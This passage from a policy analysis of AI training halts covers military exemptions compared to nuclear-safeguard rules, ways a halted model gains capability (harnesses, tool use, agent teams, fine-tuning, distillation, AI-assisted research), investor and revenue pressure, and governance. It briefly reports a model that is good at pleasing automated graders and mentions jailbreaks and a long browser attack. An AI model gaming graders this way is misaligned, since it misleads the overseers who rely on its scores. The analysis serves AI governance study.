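Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that the full penalties for its refusal could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. A smaller company with one large government contract might have given in.

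Anthropic's refusal also did not prevent the military from using AI in the ways the company feared. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI and xAI, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. A developer that refuses keeps its conscience clear and perhaps protects its reputation, but it changes what the customer can do only if the other developers refuse too.

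The dispute also showed how little control a developer has after delivery. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it could not know whether anyone had broken those limits. If Heron were already on a classified network when a test triggered a halt, its developer could ask for it back but could not switch it off. What happens to a halted model should therefore be settled before the government installs it.

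A developer still has one source of power, its control over the next version, so during a halt it could leave Heron with the military but decline to supply anything better.

The appeals court's decision could weaken even that position, because the majority treated the possibility of a model shutting down during an operation as a legitimate security concern. A future defence secretary might apply the same reasoning to a company that promises in its safety policy to withdraw a model after a dangerous finding. This is an inference, since the ruling did not concern a halt, and the full court could still reject the ruling.

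### The submarine exemption in nuclear inspections

Arms control has dealt with this problem before. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to make nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear material to check that they don't. But the treaty does not ban other military uses of nuclear energy. Some governments wanted to keep the option of having submarines that run on reactors but carry no nuclear weapons.

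Under paragraph 14 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard inspection agreement (INFCIRC/153, drawn up in the early 1970s), a country that wants to remove nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use must first tell the agency. It must also confirm that the use won't break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will use the material for nuclear explosives while inspections are suspended.

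The country and the agency then agree on an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections will not apply. The country must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency's agreement covers matters such as timing and reporting, and it cannot involve approving the military activity or having classified knowledge of it. In effect, the agency knows how much uranium has gone into the submarine programme but has to trust the country about what happens there.

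The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and outside estimates put the fuel in a British or American submarine at hundreds of kilograms. A dishonest country could therefore use a submarine programme as cover for building several weapons.

No country had used paragraph 14 by September 2021, when Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help. Canada had planned to buy some in the 1980s but dropped the idea. Australia promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and its partners planned to supply sealed reactor units that would need no refuelling. China still accused the three countries of exploiting a loophole, even though Australia had a good inspection record. An uninspected military AI programme would therefore provoke a stronger reaction.

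An AI agreement could copy some of this. A defence ministry could declare that it had taken Heron, promise not to train it, report how many copies it ran and on how many chips, and give up its access on a set date. That would be much better than a blanket exclusion like the EU's, which requires no notice.

The comparison with uranium fails because Heron's weights are a file that can be copied. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a kilogram inside a submarine is not also in a warehouse, but a ministry could return one copy of the weights and keep another without any discrepancy appearing in the inspectors' records.

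The permitted use is also much closer to the forbidden one for Heron than for a submarine reactor. Somebody would have to remove the reactor's fuel and process it to make a bomb, but Heron could write code for its successor during ordinary work, and its answers could become training data. The more useful Heron is to a military laboratory, the harder it will be to tell permitted use from forbidden research.

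The nuclear exemption in paragraph 14 also concerns only countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, including the United States, Russia and China, don't need it, because the treaty doesn't require inspections of their military material. In AI, by contrast, the countries most likely to demand an exemption are the ones that lead the field, and a halt that doesn't bind them would have little effect.

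### How an exemption could undo a halt

An international halt might stop all training of Heron and comparable models but let defence ministries keep using the models they have. This exemption is narrower than the full one, but it could still end the halt in four steps.

1. The military comes to depend on Heron. Something similar has already happened, since the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude even after its own secretary had called the supplier a security risk. It also had other suppliers to turn to. Under a halt covering every developer, it might have no better model to move to.

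2. The military then wants improvements. Michael's remarks show that the Pentagon cares about staying at the frontier, and its staff notice when their tools fall behind. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, although the official blamed missing features such as agents rather than a weaker model. Improving the model itself requires training. The inference is that the demand would grow during a halt, particularly if officials suspected a rival of cheating.

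3. It pays for them. The Pentagon has funded AI companies on a large scale, and Anthropic built dedicated models for national security users. Nobody has shown that a defence ministry has paid for training that a halt forbade. A likelier beginning is a contract for something modest, such as adapting Heron to a new kind of radar. That is still training, and the developer would keep its engineers, chips and test environments ready for more.

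4. It supports lifting the halt. This step is wholly inferred. The dispute with Anthropic shows that the Pentagon will use severe pressure against a company that restricts its use of a model, and that at least one court will defer to its judgement. It doesn't show that the Pentagon would campaign against a halt, and there appears to be no public evidence that it pressed OpenAI to resume training in 2026.

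There are reasons to doubt the last step. In June the US government pushed in the other direction when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Officials may also disagree. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite Lutnick's comments about the company (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Some generals might prefer a halt that froze a rival's programme.

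Military pressure to end a halt would probably depend on how many developers had stopped training. If only one stops, a defence ministry can buy from another, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. That hurts the careful company but gives the ministry little reason to fight the halt. If all of them stop, the ministry can get a better model only by ending the halt or breaking it. The exemption is therefore most dangerous to a halt by all developers, which would otherwise work best.

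A full exemption would remove this pressure, but only by giving the military what it wanted. The military could keep training Heron while civilian developers stopped, and it would have little reason to seek an end to a halt that didn't apply to it. The public would see a frozen model and might believe that progress had stopped while the military trained the next one on a classified network.

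## Can a model gain capability after training stops?

A model can become more capable after training stops. A training halt fixes the model's weights, but its abilities also depend on how much computing power it gets per task and on the software people build around it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on a reasoning test in one setup and 100% in another, with the same weights.

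OpenAI's framework accounts for the possibility that a model gains capability after training stops. It calls for testing with the model's strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best supporting software available at the time. Even so, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. A model could therefore turn out to exceed a capability threshold months after its last training run, while customers are using it.

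### One model, two scores

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, rather than counting the share of games won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

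The two setups differ mainly in what the model remembers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it keeps between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores and an even wider gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% on an adapted one.

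An experiment from July shows why memory matters. At the time, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on two settings that the company already used in ChatGPT, one to retain the reasoning and one to summarise old material. Without any retraining, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

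The gap in Astra's scores shows that testing a model in only one setup can badly underestimate its capabilities. If this happened in a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer could miss a halt trigger.

OpenAI builds these memory features into its own products, so the 70.3% understates what its customers already had, and the gap does not show that Astra improved by 30 points after its release. Nor does the gap make Astra better than its rivals, since Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defends that harness as the fair way to compare companies. That is a good argument for using it to rank models, but a safety test should use the stronger setup because an attacker will use whatever works.

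The result is also weak evidence about danger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of the September version of Astra, points out that the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals, unlike the real world. Nobody can calculate how much extra hacking skill 30 points on puzzle games represents.

### More computing per answer

Developers usually let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers. On the standard harness, the September Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. More reasoning didn't always raise the score, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off.

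The reasoning setting hardly mattered on the adapted harness. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning off and between 98% and 99.9% at every other level. So Astra with good memory and no extra reasoning easily beat Astra with poor memory and maximum reasoning. A halt that limited reasoning but ignored software would barely have lowered Astra's score here.

It might not have saved money either. The standard run cost $38,166 at the low setting and $26,098 at the maximum, presumably because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off. But these games are now easy for Astra, and computing power probably matters more on harder work. Its browser attack, described earlier, took 29 hours, and a strict limit on computing power per task might have stopped it.

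### Better software and teams of agents

In 2025, people were already using added software to get better results from finished models. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the best commercial model without such software scored 37.6% on the older ARC-AGI-2 test, at $2.20 a task. A system that refined the answers of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at about $30 a task. Because the two results came from different models, the comparison is only a rough measure of what the software added.

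More recently, Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, reported a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. Strands ran the test itself, and ARC Prize keeps some games private, so the two scores may not cover the same games. Even if the true gain is much smaller, an outside developer achieved it with a model that was already on sale.

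Models can also make their own tools. When testers gave Astra a harness in which it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, then added others for combat and for tracking moving guards. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. A rule denying the model specialised tools would be nearly useless if the model could still write and run programs.

Stronger models may gain more from the same tools. Anthropic let Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 keep files of notes while playing the card game Slay the Spire, and the notes improved Fable's performance three times as much as Opus's. This is only one game, but it suggests that the models most likely to trigger a halt may also have the most room to gain capability after training stops.

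Running several agents together is another way to do this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which agents separately write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system was built on an open-weight model and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 without internet access. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, so using several agents explains only part of it, and the size of that part is unknown.

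A team of agents can be more likely to solve a problem than a single agent. If each agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent agents will solve it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The gain is usually smaller in practice, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The user must also be able to recognise the right answer. This is easy in hacking, where the user can see whether an attack worked, so teams are a particular concern for a model halted over its cyber abilities.

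### Fine-tuning by customers

Fine-tuning changes the weights of a customer's version of a model, so it is training in the ordinary sense. But a developer could halt its own training runs and leave its fine-tuning service open. OpenAI's framework lists enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant features among the changes that can require a new assessment of an existing model. The always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September would be an obvious example of a significant feature.

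The framework has looser rules for individual variants. A fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This rule is sensible for a shop's customer-service bot, but it gives no guidance for a halted model. It is also unclear whether the order to halt "further development" covers training by a customer.

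Further training after the halt should count as a way for a model to gain capability. OpenAI's cyber variant of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that further training can substantially change what a user gets, though most of that change is probably fewer refusals rather than greater skill. A developer can close its own fine-tuning service, but nobody can stop users from fine-tuning an open-weight model. On each test, one of the entries Frieder selected used weights that had been through further reinforcement learning.

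### Training other models on its answers

A halted model can also help train other models through distillation. Distillation requires only the model's answers, so its weights never have to leave the developer's machines.

Anthropic said in June that it had identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It did not say how much those models gained. The technique also has legitimate uses. Frieder used a form of it to help fit a large model onto limited hardware, and the same system records its agents' exact output for distillation and later reinforcement learning. Customers of a closed model see less because companies hide much of the model's reasoning, but they can still save every answer.

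Distillation is better at copying an ability into other models than at improving it. A model trained on the answers of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, would probably be somewhat weaker than Heron, so the best model in the world would be no better than before. But the copy might lack Heron's safeguards, and its owner may not have agreed to any halt. Even developers that have stopped training can store Heron's answers and train on them when the halt ends. Filters such as Anthropic's can make the answers harder to collect, but they can't take back answers that someone has already saved.

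### Research that waits for the halt to end

The developer can do the same with research. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The September version had fallen short of that level. OpenAI defines High as an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is a threshold, not a measurement of how much faster research goes. Such an assistant might save one researcher a few hours a week and another several days.

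Anthropic reports that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. In another project, Mythos 5 worked largely by itself for more than a week on genetic data from 138 species, and it designed and trained a machine learning model to match cells that do the same job. Anthropic reports that this model outperformed a recent one published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. A small biology model is far from a successor to Mythos, but a halt that covered only the training of Mythos and its successors would not have prevented a served model from training another one.

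Speeding up part of a job tenfold speeds up the whole job by much less. If Heron does half the work of designing its successor ten times faster, and the other half takes as long as before, the job takes 55% of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast.

Using Heron to help design a successor could cancel the effect of a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people alone need 12 months to design the successor, that Heron doubles their speed, and that the training run takes four months. If the halt bars training for the first six months, it ends just as the design is finished, so the successor is ready after ten months, the same as with no halt.

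| What happens | Design finished | Successor trained | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Month 6 | Month 10 | None |
| Halt, and staff design with Heron | Month 6 | Month 10 | None |
| Halt, and staff design without Heron until it ends | Month 9 | Month 13 | 3 months |
| Halt, and all design work stops too | Month 12 | Month 16 | 6 months |

In the second case, the developer could announce a six-month halt and lose no time if design needed no training. But researchers test many ideas by training small models, so a halt would slow them down only if it covered those runs and not just the largest ones.

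The need for people to choose which experiments are worth running might still limit progress, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, doubts it. He reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest on a test of this kind of judgement, but mentions criticism that the test has serious problems. He also finds Astra bad at working out what its user wants and good at pleasing automated graders, so a developer that relied on it for months during a halt might end up with many designs that look better than they are.

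### What a halt would have to cover

| Limit on the halted model | What it would restrain | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | New abilities and weaker refusals in customers' variants | Firms could not adapt the model to their own work |
| A cap on computing per task | Very long attempts and large teams of agents | Big jobs would stop or need splitting up |
| Fewer tools | Running code, browsing and keeping long-term notes | Agents would lose much of their usefulness |
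| Repeat testing | Gains that nobody noticed at release | New features would arrive later |
| No use for AI research | Designs that wait for training to resume | Outside AI researchers would lose a tool, and the developer's staff would lose more |

Repeat testing offers the most benefit for the burden it imposes. It doesn't affect most customers on most days, and without it a developer can't know whether the other limits are necessary. OpenAI promises to reassess its tests "as needed", which leaves the timing to the company. The tests should also include software built by outsiders, since Strands apparently got far more from Opus 5 than the official setup did.

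Limits on tools and computing do more to restrict legitimate use. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A cap low enough to prevent a long cyberattack might also prevent work like this. Customers could also get around the cap by splitting a task among several accounts.

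Developers can also only partly enforce tool limits. A developer can remove code execution and memory from its own app, but a customer using the API can store notes and run programs the model writes on another computer, then send the results back with the next request. These limits make the most sense when a cyber capability or a sign of misalignment triggered the halt, and even then only alongside monitoring.

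A ban on research use would affect the public very little, because users such as novelists and hospitals don't need Heron to design Heron's successor. It would mainly hurt the developer, whose engineers would have to work on the next model without their best tool while rivals kept theirs. Outsiders would also find a breach very hard to detect, because an engineer may ask Heron to write code whether they are designing its successor or repairing the company's website.

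## How do revenue and investors press a developer to lift a halt?

Income from a model that triggered a training halt can cover a developer's expenses during the halt, which makes a short halt easier to keep. But strong sales also show how much a successor could earn, which can increase the pressure to resume training. Anthropic's investors don't have the votes to end a halt themselves, and they exert pressure mainly through the share price and contracts.

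### Why a halted model loses value

A developer still earns revenue from a halted model while rivals improve theirs. PitchBook's June analyst note, *Anthropic* (2026), puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. At the six-month rate, a quarter of the lead remains after a year. Revenue should fall more slowly, because customers have built Anthropic's coding product into their software pipelines and compliance systems, and changing those is expensive.

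Still, most of Anthropic's customers can leave. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many contracts let the customer cut its usage or leave with little or no notice. A bank tired of waiting for a better model can send its requests to another company instead of complaining.

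Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice and took a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

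A private company doesn't have to publish its quarterly revenue, so outsiders can follow these finances in detail only because Anthropic was selling shares to the public. OpenAI was at an earlier stage of its own offering in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

### Bills that assume a successor

By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure over the next two decades. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It owes much of this money no matter how little customers use its models. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments.

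Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models in the first half of the year, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. A full training halt would remove the main use for many of the research chips.

Some of the financing also gets more expensive over time. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that fund Anthropic's chip rent and carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic drew the full $42 billion, the debt would grow by about $3.8 billion in the first year of a halt. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so if a halt reduced revenue, a developer in Anthropic's position could lose funding as well.

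Anthropic's share price also depends on better models. Its offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*. That valuation, about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. A 10% fall in the share price would cost shareholders about $150 billion, nearly nine times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

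Employees are among those shareholders. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so most of their holdings still depended on the later price. A long halt would also give researchers who want to train new models a reason to join a rival.

A halt triggered by AI research would be the hardest to explain to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Such a halt would therefore interrupt the plan that investors were paying for.

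### How the pressure reaches the person who decides

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, halts training in January. By March a rival's model writes better code, and some large customers move part of their work to it. In April the quarterly figures show slower growth, and analysts ask the chief executive when the next model is coming. The share price falls, and by summer the board wants a date for the next model.

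Financial pressure can influence the decision to lift a halt even if nobody argues that money matters more than safety. The chief executive has to decide whether the safeguards are now good enough, and the evidence is usually ambiguous. Under that pressure, a board might accept a safety case in July that it would have sent back in January, and its members might honestly believe that the evidence had improved.

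If a government ordered the halt, politicians would face pressure too. Index funds and workplace retirement accounts could soon give many Americans a stake in Anthropic, according to Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) reported that companies in the chip supply chain planned to buy about $26 billion of the shares on offer. A long halt could reduce both those companies' orders and the value of their Anthropic shares, which would give them reason to lobby against it.

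### Is a halt affordable?

A developer with a popular model and plenty of cash can afford to wait. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its offering and still had $131 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that it then sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, which brought in another $79 billion before fees. Its commitments average about $45 billion a year over two decades, so the combined $210 billion would cover them for more than four years without revenue. The actual payments are probably less even, and the company also has to pay salaries, but a halt of a few months would not threaten its survival.

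The US government's order in June partly tested this argument. Anthropic had to switch off its two newest models for the last 18 days of the second quarter, and it still made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. However, the models had been on sale for only three days before the order, so customers had had little time to switch to them, and the older models stayed in service. Withdrawing a model that brings in half of a company's revenue would do far more financial damage.

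A halt might improve a developer's financial results for a quarter or two. Anthropic was short of computing power in the summer, and the capacity it rented at short notice cost much more than its long-term supply. During a halt, it could use its research chips to serve customers, provided the chips were suitable and there was enough demand. This would also give it a reason to sell the halted model as widely as possible.

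If a rich developer ended a three-month halt and said it lacked the money to continue, the claim would be hard to believe. But a developer that can afford a halt may still want to end it, and how strongly it wants to depends partly on who may use the model during the halt.

### Three access rules over four quarters

The numbers in this example are invented. If anyone can use Heron, the developer earns $10 billion from it in the first quarter of the halt and 10% less in each later quarter, as rivals improve. If only vetted users have access, the developer earns 30% as much. Its bills are $8 billion a quarter, whether it trains or not.

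If the developer resumes training immediately, a successor is ready by the third quarter and would earn $15 billion a quarter if it were widely available. The successor probably has the same dangerous ability, so the same access rule applies to it. The example leaves out older models.

| Access rule | Revenue during the halt | Balance after bills | Revenue if training resumes at once | Gain from resuming |
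|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | $0 | −$32.0 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Restricted service | $10.3 billion | −$21.7 billion | $14.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Wide service | $34.4 billion | +$2.4 billion | $49.0 billion | $14.6 billion |

Withdrawing Heron loses the developer the most revenue, but gives it no immediate financial reason to resume training, because it couldn't sell the successor either. It would lobby against the access rule instead, since returning Heron to general sale would be worth $34.4 billion. If Heron stays widely available, the developer can pay its bills, but it also has the most to gain from ending the training halt.

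The relief is also temporary. Under wide service, Heron leaves a surplus of $2 billion in the first quarter, $1 billion in the second and almost nothing in the third. By the fourth quarter the developer is losing $0.7 billion, while a successor would have brought in $7.7 billion more than Heron does. A review six months into the halt would therefore take place just as the surplus was disappearing.

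The result depends heavily on how much the developer saves by not training. If it could save $3 billion a quarter by canceling contracts or renting out idle chips, the gain from resuming would shrink from $14.6 billion to $2.6 billion. If it saved $4 billion a quarter, it would make more money over the year by staying halted. Such savings are harder to make under commitments like Anthropic's, much of which it must pay regardless of use.

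A halt that covers every developer would not remove the financial incentive to resume training. If rivals also stopped, Heron might keep earning $10 billion a quarter, but a developer that secretly broke the halt would still gain $10 billion over the year, and probably more, because nobody else would have a model as good as the successor.

The example also leaves out accidents. If resuming carried a 5% chance of a disaster that cost the developer $300 billion, the expected loss of $15 billion would cancel the gain. But other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster, so a developer that counted only its own losses would resume too early. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports.

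### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's October prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic conceded there that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had got around them before (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). It also warned that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

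Anthropic's prospectus gave investors no reason to expect a long halt by the company alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company.

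It is harder for a company to promise investors that the government won't intervene. After the June order, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, wrote that investors had to consider whether Anthropic's valuation reflected the government's willingness to switch off its main product overnight. The prospectus covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon at length, and Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks.

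Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research, which the company meets if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic (2026) announced that it began its roadshow, the presentations at which a company sells its shares to investors, on the same day.

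Investors still wanted Anthropic's shares. The company had expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share, but charged $83. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows. Shares rise for many reasons, and some buyers may have seen faster AI research as good news.

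Anthropic deserves credit for making this finding in the middle of a share sale, but the finding was easier to make because it didn't oblige the company to stop training. Under its policy, Anthropic responds by recording its AI development more closely, doing more security research and testing alignment more thoroughly. If the same finding had required a halt, Anthropic would have had to tell investors that it was stopping work in the week it asked them for more than $55 billion. That pressure is a strong reason not to leave such a finding to the company alone.

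Selling shares pushes a company towards disclosure because misleading investors is illegal. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the finding, but Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Commercial secrecy, however, limits what outsiders can check. METR, which reviewed some of the underlying evidence, could not publish certain forecasts because Anthropic had removed information that might help its competitors.

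### Commercial influence in 2026

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training in February, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points to the timing but calls the company's defence "substantive". Semafor reported that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". There appears to be no public evidence that investors asked for the change.

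Fear of competitors is partly a commercial motive, because a developer that falls behind loses customers and funding. But a charity competing with careless rivals might have made the same choice. The timing shows how much money was at stake, but it does not prove that money decided the matter.

There is better evidence that customer complaints led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Customers had objected to Fable's cost, its refusals and its data-retention rule. Mowshowitz mentions the data rule among the reasons for third-quarter growth that he considers disappointing. In early September, Anthropic released versions that addressed all three objections.

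OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on the same day and warned customers that the model's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Axios contrasted Anthropic's "commercially friendly note" with OpenAI's more sober one, and reported that Anthropic could publish its prospectus as early as the following week.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced different problems that week and could have moved in opposite directions without either thinking about investors. Anthropic was narrowing unusually broad filters, and a doctor's complaint about a blocked question is useful evidence that a filter is wrong. OpenAI was releasing its first Critical model. Part of the explanation may still be that the company closer to its share sale was more eager to please.

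OpenAI delayed Astra while preparing for its own share offering, which is evidence that a company will give up some revenue for safety. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much it lost in sales. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because of Astra's quality, so the delay doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI badly.

Commercial motives can also favour caution. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg in June that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, because an order like the one against Anthropic could cost it billions. If he was right, a voluntary delay in August was cheaper than a forced withdrawal in September. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but it suggests that the threat of a larger loss can persuade a developer to accept a delay.

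Investors do not always want a model to stay on sale. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, yet its report of a jailbreak led to the June withdrawal. Amazon's researchers may have been genuinely alarmed, but the company also sells competing models, and analysts told Roytburg that it had less to fear than most investors if Anthropic did badly.

### Could Anthropic's structure withstand investors?

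Anthropic's outside shareholders can't lift a halt by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. The strategic partners that hold most of another class of stock have no vote except where the law requires one.

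This is strong protection against an activist fund that buys shares and demands a new model by spring, but weaker protection against insiders. Mowshowitz reports that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Both groups own shares whose value a long halt could reduce. But many of them also joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, so they might defend a halt more fiercely than any trustee. It would be better to know how they would act before a halt begins.

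The trust also has indirect power. It chooses directors, who supervise the executives who decide whether to resume training. It could replace a board that ended a halt recklessly, but the training run might be over by then. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors legal protection if they halt training. They have to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A shareholder who sued over lost profits would have a harder case than at an ordinary company. But the duty to balance doesn't require a halt, and under Delaware law only shareholders, not people the model might harm, can sue to enforce it.

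Suppliers and lenders are harder to resist than shareholders because their power comes from contracts. Anthropic will owe its cloud providers the same money no matter how cautious a board the trust appoints, and Google can tie funding to revenue regardless of how many votes it has.

OpenAI relies instead on a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's board under an October 2025 restructuring. The company is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general obtained terms that let a safety committee stop a model's release and forbid directors to consider shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's public-benefit status more important than OpenAI's foundation and suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of it. On safety questions, OpenAI's rule is stricter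 as written, since Anthropic's directors must give profits some weight.

The OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees are meant to lack. It received about a quarter of OpenAI in the restructuring, so a halt that lowered the company's value would also leave the foundation with less money for charity. The safety committee has explicit power to stop releases, but that power is better suited to keeping a halted model off the market than to preventing the training of its successor.

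## How does user dependence make withdrawal harder?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back within days because users protested. A developer that withdraws a halted model could face similar protests, and could also break its customers' software. Withdrawal is much easier if a weaker model can handle most of the customers' tasks. The hardest case, withdrawing the best model on the market after customers have relied on it for a year, appears to be untested.

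### How dependence grows

Programmers build software around a particular model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied open-source applications that ran on models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later retired. In 94% of cases, the programmers had written the model's name into the program, not into a settings file. Replacing the model took a median of six new lines of code in simple applications but nearly 700 in those built on a fine-tuned model, because the tuning doesn't carry over.

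Kim estimates that 82% of the replacements came after the old model had shut down. Some of these applications were probably no longer in use, but reviewers classed 40% of the late replacements as repairs to a working product. Some failures were hard to notice, such as an application for identifying dog breeds that had been answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

Contracts also make withdrawal harder, because a company may promise its own customers a continuous service that depends on a model someone else can switch off. The company may not know about this dependence, because the model can be inside a supplier's chatbot or coding tool, as Forrester's *Total Recall* points out.

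Staff may also lose practice at doing the work themselves. If a bank has spent two years using Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, to check loan files, it may no longer employ enough people who can check them by hand. This is an inference. The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 did not test it because other AI models were available each time.

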